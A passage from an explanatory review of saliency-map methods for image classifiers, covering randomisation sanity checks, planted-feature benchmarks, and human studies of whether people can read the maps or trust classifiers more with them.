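Each starting signal is half of the shared vector (1, 1) plus or minus half of the difference vector (1, −1). Multiplying by $M$ triples the shared part and leaves the difference unchanged. After $n$ layers, the difference is $1/3^n$ as large as the shared part, so it is barely visible in a map scaled for display.

Negative weights can prevent this. If the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are −1 instead of 1, each layer triples the difference and leaves the shared part unchanged, and the cosine similarity after one layer is −0.80. Positive weights don't always erase the class either, since a layer that passed each unit straight through would keep the two signals apart. The argument applies only to layers that mix their units, as convolutional and fully connected layers generally do. Real layers differ from one another, but a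 long product of mixing matrices with positive entries still pushes all starting signals towards one direction.

This is the core of an argument by Sixt and colleagues (2020). According to Deng and colleagues, researchers have extended the conclusion that the map doesn't depend on the network's decision to Deep Taylor decomposition, the αβ version of relevance propagation, MWP, PatternAttribution, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. Researchers have also tested the related prediction that these maps barely change when the network's last layers are randomised.

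The matrix example fits Guided Backpropagation less well, because that method keeps negative weights and removes negative signals instead. Nie and colleagues (2018) gave a separate explanation, which Deng and colleagues summarise as partial recovery of the input image. A filter is active where the image resembles its pattern, so adding up the active filters with positive weights roughly reproduces the original patch, whatever the exact weights are. The class changes the weights, so it changes the values in the map more than the outlines. This agrees with Gu and Tresp's measurements.

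Subtraction helps because it cancels the part that the two signals share. In the example, the "cat" signal minus the "dog" signal is (1, −1) at every depth. The shared part cancels completely only if both signals start with the same total. Otherwise some of it remains, and the layers amplify it. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left out the normalisation in c-MWP. Its accuracy on the difficult VOC images fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the accuracy of pointing at the centre of the image.

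The argument doesn't cover the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, which keep both negative weights and negative signals during backpropagation. It also doesn't cover occlusion maps or RISE, which don't use backpropagation. Methods it doesn't cover can still discriminate poorly between classes for other reasons, such as the absolute values in a gradient map or the single weight per feature map in Grad-CAM.

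## Controls with a known answer: randomised networks and planted features

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph, but researchers can set up cases where they know part of the answer. If they erase what a classifier has learned by randomising its network, a faithful map should change. They can also train a classifier on pictures containing a planted mark that it needs for high accuracy, and a faithful map should highlight that mark.

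### Randomising the network

An edge detector marks every sharp change of brightness in a picture. The result can look much like a saliency map, although no classifier is involved. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, wanted to know which saliency methods do more than this. Their procedure was:

1. Make a map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
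3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Its main network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which it randomised in 17 steps. It used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing as well.

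They measured similarity in four ways: rank correlation with the signs of the values, rank correlation without them, correlation between histograms of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their maps did not change on any network, however many layers the team randomised. Guided Grad-CAM had agreed best with occlusion maps in the 2016 comparison. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Since Grad-CAM passed on its own, the failure probably comes from Guided Backpropagation, which supplies the fine outlines. Those outlines are therefore poor evidence of what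 a network has learned.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were clustered with those of the two failing methods, at the high end. Perhaps two maps that each show a smooth blob on a flat background get a high SSIM score wherever the blobs are.

Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values both gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomisation, but the signed rank correlation went to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input. For example, suppose three pixels of a handwritten digit are background, with value 0, and three are ink, with value 1. If the gradients at the ink pixels are 3, −2 and 1 in the trained network and −1, 2 and 3 in the randomised one, the maps are (0, 0, 0,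 3, −2, 1) and (0, 0, 0, −1, 2, 3). The absolute values of the ink pixels are in opposite orders, but the rank correlation of absolute values across all six pixels is still 0.74 because the background is zero in both maps. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.35.

Even a random convolutional filter can produce edges. The team showed this for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

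$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, $a$ is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the edge shows up in the map.

The same study also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps can't show any real relation between pictures and labels. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit, which a reader could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

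### What the objections leave standing

A map that stays the same may have been right both times. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, while a trained network responds to it because it determines the label. Most ImageNet pictures also have one main object in the centre. They therefore propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks $t$:

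$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of picture $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network.

They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked both photographs when the network was untrained and only the espresso after fine-tuning. It therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

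The evidence consists of example maps rather than measurements, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It is consistent with the finding that this method's maps are nearly the same for every class, because a network trained to ignore baboons may suppress them in its early layers, which would make the baboon faint in the map for any class. The evidence also doesn't help someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, for which the maps from trained and random weights still look alike.

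Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. When they replaced the 30 most salient patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred ones, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, but these methods did worse under randomisation. Several members of the team had helped to invent relevance propagation and so had an interest in the outcome, but their two explanations for the conflict can be checked independently.

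One is that noise gets an excellent score. For each patch, SSIM multiplies a comparison of the two maps' average values by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the maps' values in the patch and $c$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, unless $c$ is large compared with the variances. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their good scores.

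The other explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of activations is at least $K$ times as large as another group of equal size. When random weights give the larger group a positive total contribution, the probability that the smaller group's contribution exceeds it is at most

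$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan K$$

which is about 6% for $K = 5$. In networks such as ResNet-34, some connections skip over layers, and randomising one late layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would then be unfaithful.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation changes the map at all, so it can't rank the methods that pass. Their second explanation doesn't account for maps that stay the same after every layer has been randomised, so the result for Guided Grad-CAM on ordinary ImageNet pictures still holds.

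Researchers still draw conclusions that the randomisation test can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its transformer layer by layer and took the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that they show what the network responds to, but random dots would have produced the same low similarity.

### Planting an object

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it marks the right evidence. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects into photographs of scenes, for example a dog into a bamboo forest. Their benchmark, BAM, has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 1,000 pictures of each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each relied on:

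| Test pictures | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The object is therefore much more important to the object classifier, and a faithful map should show this difference. Yang and Kim measured the difference as the average importance of the object's pixels for the object classifier minus the same average for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of all the saliency methods.

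In a finer version of the test, they trained scene classifiers with dogs in every picture of one, two or more of the ten scene classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered the accuracy for that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. As dogs were added to more classes, the importance that Grad-CAM gave them fell closely in line with their shrinking effect on accuracy. The other saliency methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation traced the dog's outline in every case.

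They also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it had almost no effect on the network's scores. All the saliency methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog's region much more importance in over 80% of the pictures. The plain gradient did well here but poorly in the comparison between classifiers, so the ranking of methods depends on which error a researcher cares about.

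### A mark the classifier has to use

BAM compares two levels of importance but gives no correct value for either. Zhou, Booth and colleagues wanted a stricter standard in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so the birds were useless for predicting the label. Then they altered part of every picture that had one of the two labels, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network can do better than chance on new pictures only by detecting the alteration.

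Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. For these, the team computed the share of a map's total importance that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A uniform map would have scored 40%.

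The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. A network can classify a picture based on the lack of a watermark in a corner, in which case the empty corner is the evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the same region in both classes.

The 100% standard may be slightly too strict, because a network might detect a hue shift by comparing the altered region with its surroundings, in which case the surroundings should get some of the importance. But that doesn't explain why, for most combinations of method and alteration, the share assigned to the altered region either barely rose or fluctuated during training. The networks must have come to rely more on the alteration as their accuracy rose, so the share should have risen too. SHAP with watermarks showed this increase most clearly.

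The researchers in these experiments know where to look, unlike someone who inspects maps for an unknown fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal an artefact the user didn't know about. The explanations they tested were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the network didn't use. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown artefacts.

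### The same mark without the information

A saliency map may highlight a planted mark because the network uses it to classify the picture, or only because the mark is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated these explanations by training convolutional networks on pictures of cats and dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the class. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

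The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. The maps barely showed this difference. In all three settings, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, but only about the average when the same picture had no watermark. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter that used no network also highlighted the watermark.

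The team then reversed the colour encoding, so bright pixels had low values instead of high ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same in the two settings where some training pictures had watermarks. All three methods therefore seem to respond at least partly to raw pixel values.

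A saliency map may be faithful when it assigns some importance to an uninformative watermark. Networks that had never seen the watermark became slightly less accurate when it appeared, so it did affect their output. But that doesn't explain why the maps hardly differ between a network that depends on the watermark and one that has learned it is uninformative. The result also covers only Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation, not the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which did best in the randomisation tests and on BAM.

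Clark and colleagues question the well-known case in which relevance maps highlighted a source tag on horse photographs. Their results suggest that the maps might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues altered the pictures and confirmed that the classifier did rely on the tag.

### From planted marks to ordinary photographs

Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on BAM may still fail on real photographs, but they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. This argument is reasonable for pasted dogs, which are large and sharply outlined. It is less convincing for a hue shift or a missing watermark, which may be harder to mark on a heatmap than the wheel of a car. Yona and Greenfeld's results also show that a method can fail one task and pass another, so one failure doesn't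 rule out a method for every task.

A planted mark also differs from most natural evidence because it is the only useful clue. In a real photograph, hull, sail and water may all indicate a boat. Zhou and colleagues made the birds partly informative again by keeping each original label with probability $r$. For a nearly perfect classifier, Shapley values should then give the altered region at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. As $r$ rose, the region's share of credit in SHAP maps fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

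They advise developers to do a "dry run" before using a saliency method on a real classifier, by training another classifier that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. If developers use their own photographs and network design for this test, the two classifiers differ much less. The remaining difference is between the planted feature and whatever unknown features the real classifier uses.

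### Several controls on one question

On real data, researchers can combine controls that each rule out a different explanation. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The study used three convolutional networks and 1,345 X-ray views with outlined cancers. The peak of the Grad-CAM map hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in the others. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

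A second score compares the importance per pixel inside and outside the cancer:

$$\lambda_E = \log_2 \frac{\text{importance per pixel in the cancer}}{\text{importance per pixel in the rest of the breast}}$$

A uniform map scores 0, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The first two columns below give the score in dense breasts minus the score in other breasts. The last two give how much larger the unadjusted gap is than each control's gap, with $p$-values corrected for multiple tests.

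| Map | Unadjusted gap (bits) | Gap adjusted for type of case | Excess over conspicuity map | Excess over randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | 0.42 ($p$ = 0.33) | 0.84 ($p$ = 0.0125) |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | 0.18 ($p$ = 0.67) | 0.67 ($p$ = 0.0125) |
| Occlusion map | −1.27 | −0.56 | 0.83 ($p$ = 0.0125) | not tested |

Much of the gap arises because cancers in dense breasts were more often calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, which all the methods tended to locate less well than solid lumps. After adjustment for this and similar differences, only the occlusion gap remained significant. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, no gap remained significant.

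The randomised networks showed no gap between dense and other breasts, so the network's architecture and the images alone did not produce the gap for Grad-CAM or, on the one network tested, for Integrated Gradients. The conspicuity map, a classifier-independent map of small spots that stand out from their surroundings, showed a gap of 0.44 bits, so cancers in dense breasts are less visible. Only the occlusion gap was significantly larger than this. For the other two methods, the visibility of the cancers could account for the whole unadjusted gap. A randomised network can't replace a conspicuity map as a control, because the randomised networks showed no gap even though the images contained this difference in visibility.

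For the removal test, Jaheen used ROAD's fill and symmetric relevance gain. The gain was positive in 94% to 99% of views, so the maps were probably related to what the classifiers used. Jaheen also filled in the cancer from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the fall after filling in other regions of the same shape. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, even after adjustment for the type of case. So some maps that missed the cancer may have been faithful to a classifier that was using something else.

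## Can people tell which class a map explains?

A low correlation between the maps for "cat" and "dog" shows that they differ, but a person who looks at one of them may still not know which animal it explains. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this in 2016 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay:

1. Take a photograph from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set in which annotators marked exactly two categories.
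2. Choose one of the two and make a saliency map for it, using AlexNet or VGG-16 fine-tuned on VOC 2007.
3. Show a worker the map without the photograph, and ask which of the two categories it depicts.
4. Count the answer as correct if the worker names the category chosen in step 2.

For each of 90 image-category pairs, the team made four maps, using Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation, and the product of each with the Grad-CAM map. Forty-three workers rated the 360 maps. Each map received nine ratings, so each method received 810. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

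| Method | Correct answers out of 810 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 496 | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution with Grad-CAM | 489 | 60.37% |
| Deconvolution | 432 | 53.33% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 360 | 44.44% |

The second row comes from the journal version of the paper, by Selvaraju and colleagues. The earlier conference version gives 61.23% for both Deconvolution with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, although it also describes Guided Grad-CAM as the best method. The journal figure fits that description, so the conference figure for Deconvolution with Grad-CAM is probably a mistake.

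Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so if workers guessed whenever they did not recognise the category, an accuracy of 61.23% means they recognised it in only about 22% of cases. The four methods did not include plain Grad-CAM, so the study measures what Grad-CAM adds to a fine-grained map, but not how well people read the coarse heatmap alone.

### How much of this could be chance

Selvaraju and colleagues give no standard errors for these percentages, but the design allows a rough estimate. For $n$ independent answers, each correct with probability $p$, the standard error of the accuracy is

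$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 810$, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. But the answers are probably not independent, since a map that confuses one worker is likely to confuse the other eight who see it. If the nine answers to each map carried no more information than one, $n$ would be 90 and the standard error would be 5.3 points. For the difference between two methods, both standard errors are multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, giving 2.5 and 7.5 points.

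| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard errors, if $n$ = 810 | Standard errors, if $n$ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation | 16.79 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM and guessing | 11.23 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation | 8.89 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Deconvolution with and without Grad-CAM | 7.04 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Guessing and Guided Backpropagation | 5.56 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

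The main result, that multiplying Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM helps people read them, holds up reasonably well under both assumptions. Whether the other results hold up depends on how strongly answers about the same map agree. One of these is that Deconvolution discriminates between classes better than Guided Backpropagation, which Selvaraju and colleagues believed they were the first to quantify.

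Neither column is exact. All four methods used the same 90 pairs, so comparing the methods pair by pair could be more precise. But each worker gave many answers, and the 90 pairs may come from only 45 photographs if the team used both categories of each, which could make the results less precise.

Guided Backpropagation did worse than guessing, which is odd. Its maps for two classes are nearly identical, so accuracy should be about 50%, since a worker who gives the same answer for both is right once. Accuracy could fall below 50% if the 90 pairs included only one category from some photographs, and if that was more often the less conspicuous one. But with a standard error of 5.3 points, chance alone would be enough to explain the result.

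### An object detector would win

If we replaced the saliency method with an object detector that blacks out everything in a photograph except the cats, workers would name the category almost every time, even though the detector never used the classifier. The task therefore measures how well a map isolates a recognisable object of the named category. A map does this if the classifier relies on the object and the map is faithful, but also if the method just tends to find objects.

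The researchers could have estimated this effect by also showing workers the output of an edge filter restricted to the annotators' box around the object. These pictures would have crisp outlines of the right animal, much like a good Guided Grad-CAM map. If workers scored 90% on them, for example, we would know that a high score is possible without any information from the network. The fine outlines in Guided Grad-CAM are also the part that remained when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and workers may need them to recognise an animal at all.

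Researchers still use this kind of test. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people, showed each of them 31 heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. One heatmap, which overlapped its object very well, was an attention check, and the study excluded anyone who got it wrong. It therefore counted answers only from people who read that heatmap as pointing to an object.

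*MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants a heatmap beside a masked copy of the photograph and let them choose one of four classes or "Not sure". The "Not sure" option is a useful addition to the 2016 design because, without it, people who have no idea must guess, and their lucky guesses inflate the score.

### Four maps and no labels

In the *distinction task* from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), a participant sees a photograph with four possible answers from the classifier and an explanation for each. The interface hides the class names, so the participant has to pick the correct answer from the explanations alone. In many of the studies, the photographs showed birds and the answers were different species. A detector that only finds the object would mark the same bird four times, so participants would have to guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

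The team compared four kinds of explanation:

- Grad-CAM heatmaps for a standard convolutional network.
- BagNet, a classifier that collects evidence for each class from small regions of the picture, draws this evidence as a heatmap, and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest sum.
- ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares regions of the picture with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that it treats as typical of a class.
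- ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the picture contains the prototype.

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in total. For the two heatmap methods, they also asked participants which of the four answers the classifier had given. These are the mean accuracies in percent, without class labels:

| Photographs and question | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
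|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, classifier right: which answer is correct? | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Birds, classifier wrong: which answer is correct? | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Birds, classifier right: which did it give? | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
| Birds, classifier wrong: which did it give? | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet, classifier right: which answer is correct? | 51.2 | 38.4 | – | – |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong: which answer is correct? | 30.0 | 26.0 | – | – |
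| ImageNet, classifier right: which did it give? | 48.0 | 46.8 | – | – |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong: which did it give? | 35.6 | 34.0 | – | – |

When the bird classifier was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM maps identified the correct species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but they identified the species the classifier had chosen 53.6% of the time. A faithful map should produce roughly this pattern, because it can show what supports the classifier's choice but not which species is correct. The 26.4% is therefore a bad result for someone who hopes to catch errors, but only weak evidence against the map's faithfulness.

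BagNet shows the opposite problem. There is little doubt that its heatmaps are faithful, because they are part of the calculation that produces the answer, and participants only had to pick the reddest of four. On bird photographs, they did so about half of the time when the classifier was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that people see the heatmaps for the leading classes as too similar. A small difference in the sums is enough to determine the classifier's answer, but people may not see it.

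Kim and colleagues repeated the studies on ImageNet pictures, which can contain several objects, while showing people the correct class label. Accuracy on the distinction task fell slightly when the classifier was right, from 51.2% to 49.2% for Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet. They suggest that the label may lead people to favour whichever heatmap best locates the named object, which would help them score well on the 2016 task. However, with 50 people per study and standard deviations of 25 to 31 points, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

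### Confidence in wrong answers

In HIVE's *agreement task*, participants see one answer with its explanation and say how confident they are that the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants believed.

| Photographs | Classifier's answer | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Correct | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Birds | Wrong | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
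| ImageNet | Correct | 70.8 | 66.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 55.2 | 64.4 | – | – |

In every case, participants believed more than half of the wrong answers. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to accept an answer when they see an explanation with it.

The results show that the explanations did little to expose errors, but not that they caused the confidence. Testing that would require a group that saw the answers without explanations. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the class names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. But people with no information may still tend to believe a computer, and if they accepted 65% of answers by default, the explanations would have added almost nothing.

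Participants still valued the explanations. They said a classifier without explanations would have to be, on average, 6.2% more accurate than one with explanations before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. They rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores, and several wrote that they had expected to do better.

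*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's treatment of prototypes. HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one responds, so participants don't follow how the classifier reached its answer. The paper also calls fine-grained ratings of vague concepts unreliable, because people quantify them very differently. Kim and colleagues had deliberately simplified both prototype methods because the full ProtoTree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The low scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply to the simplified versions. The criticism applies less to the heatmap results, especially in the distinction task, where people choose an option instead of giving a rating.

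### Guessing the classifier's mistake

A localiser is also of little use if the class in question isn't in the picture. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed people an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. They asked participants to guess which of five labels the algorithm had chosen; the other four were random ImageNet classes. Some participants also saw five saliency maps: a Grad-CAM map, a SmoothGrad map, and three from a perturbation method that keeps only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture visible.

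In the first experiment, people guessed correctly 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 63% with the maps and 73% without them. Easier photographs or better workers are unlikely to explain both results, since each experiment controlled for one of these.

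Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the error. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier relied on part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The object looks like another class | 112 | 66% | 84% |
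| The surroundings suggested an absent object | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The ImageNet label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |
| All | 200 | 63% | 73% |

The second row is closest to the 2016 Grad-CAM task because the map can highlight the other object. The maps helped slightly in this row in both experiments, but the improvement was not significant.

Nearly all of the overall loss comes from the third row. If a classifier mistakes one kind of dog for another, someone can ignore the maps and pick the option that most resembles the animal, which is easy when the other four are random classes. The maps add little to this strategy, and showing five of them on one page may distract people from it. A harder test would use similar classes as the other options, so that people couldn't rely on resemblance.

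The result in the fourth row, where people did 18 points worse with maps, is harder to excuse. Shen and Huang's example is a bathroom that the classifier labelled "shower curtain" although it may have contained no curtain. A faithful map should mark the bathroom fittings, which would be a strong hint. The row covers only 18 photographs, but the first experiment found a similar loss of 21 points. Shen and Huang suggest several reasons, including that the methods describe the network poorly when it fails and that a heatmap is the wrong format for this information. They can't say which map caused the loss, because participants always saw all five together.

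### Recognising a scene from 5% of it

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. They selected the visible area with two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152 trained to recognise scenes. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients values over connected regions of the picture. For comparison, they also selected areas using either recordings of where people looked while classifying the photograph or outlines people drew around the most relevant area.

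The 60 photographs came from six classes. Lighthouse and windmill scenes depend on one object, offices and dining rooms on combinations of objects, and deserts and wheat fields on the general look of the scene. In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 participants read a label for one second, saw an image segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar class, so a windmill segment might follow the word "lighthouse" but never "office". Guessing would be wrong half the time.

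| Error rate | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

People identified the class far more often than in the 2016 study, even with Grad-CAM. One reason may be that they saw real pixels of the photograph instead of the outlines in a Guided Backpropagation map. The task was also easier because each photograph belonged to one scene class, so the map didn't have to separate two objects.

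Neither Grad-CAM nor XRAI was better overall. For objects, Grad-CAM often selected the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top covered. In dining rooms, it tended to select the dishes on the table, which make the room easy to identify, while XRAI tended to select areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and windows. Ratings by 32 participants followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how well the segment depicted its class, Grad-CAM averaged 6.7 and XRAI 8.6 for objects, while Grad-CAM averaged 7.2 and XRAI 4.5 for indoor scenes.

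A segment that people find hard to recognise may still contain what the network used. To check this, Müller and colleagues gave the same segments to the ResNet and counted how often the right class was among its top five out of 365. For the 20 object photographs, this happened 16 times with the drawn segments, 10 times with XRAI, 7 times with gaze and 6 times with Grad-CAM. The drawn segments preserved the network's answer better than XRAI or Grad-CAM, the two methods meant to explain it. XRAI also ranked above Grad-CAM in the human results, but a difference of four photographs is weak evidence. The black cover may also make scattered patches harder for the network to classify than one compact area. Müller and colleagues suspect this is why the network did badly with the gaze segments, which people recognised without trouble.

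For indoor scenes, the network recognised none of the 5% segments, whether people or a saliency method had chosen them. As the team uncovered more of each picture, the network's accuracy rose fastest with XRAI, which overtook the other methods when about 25% of the picture was visible. People had made the most errors with XRAI's indoor segments, so the regions that matter to a network may be the ones people find least informative. But the comparison is loose because the participants never saw the larger segments.

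## Do people trust a classifier more when they see maps?

People may feel surer of a classifier after seeing a map, even if they can't tell which class the map explains. Researchers call this trust, but they measure it in different ways. Some ask people to rate a classifier, or one of its answers, on a scale. Others show several maps of the same picture and ask people to vote for one. Others record whether people accept the classifier's answer, which is closest to what matters when someone relies on it. These measures can give different results. For example, someone may prefer one of two maps while trusting neither, or rate a classifier highly and still overrule it.

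### Two networks with the same answers

Selvaraju and colleagues asked in 2016 whether maps alone could show people which of two classifiers is more reliable. They used VGG-16 and AlexNet, which had a mean average precision (mAP) of 79.09% and 69.20% on PASCAL VOC 2007. mAP measures how well a network's scores rank pictures that contain an object above those that don't. To compute the average precision for "boat", we sort all the test pictures by their boat score, highest first. At each picture that contains a boat, we calculate the share of pictures so far that contain one. The average precision is the mean of these shares. If only two pictures contain boats and they come first and third, it is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. In its simplest form, mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all the classes.

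The team then ran the following test with 54 Mechanical Turk workers:

1. Take a picture that both networks classified correctly.
2. Make the same kind of map for each network.
3. Show a worker both maps and the name of the category, with the two networks in random order.
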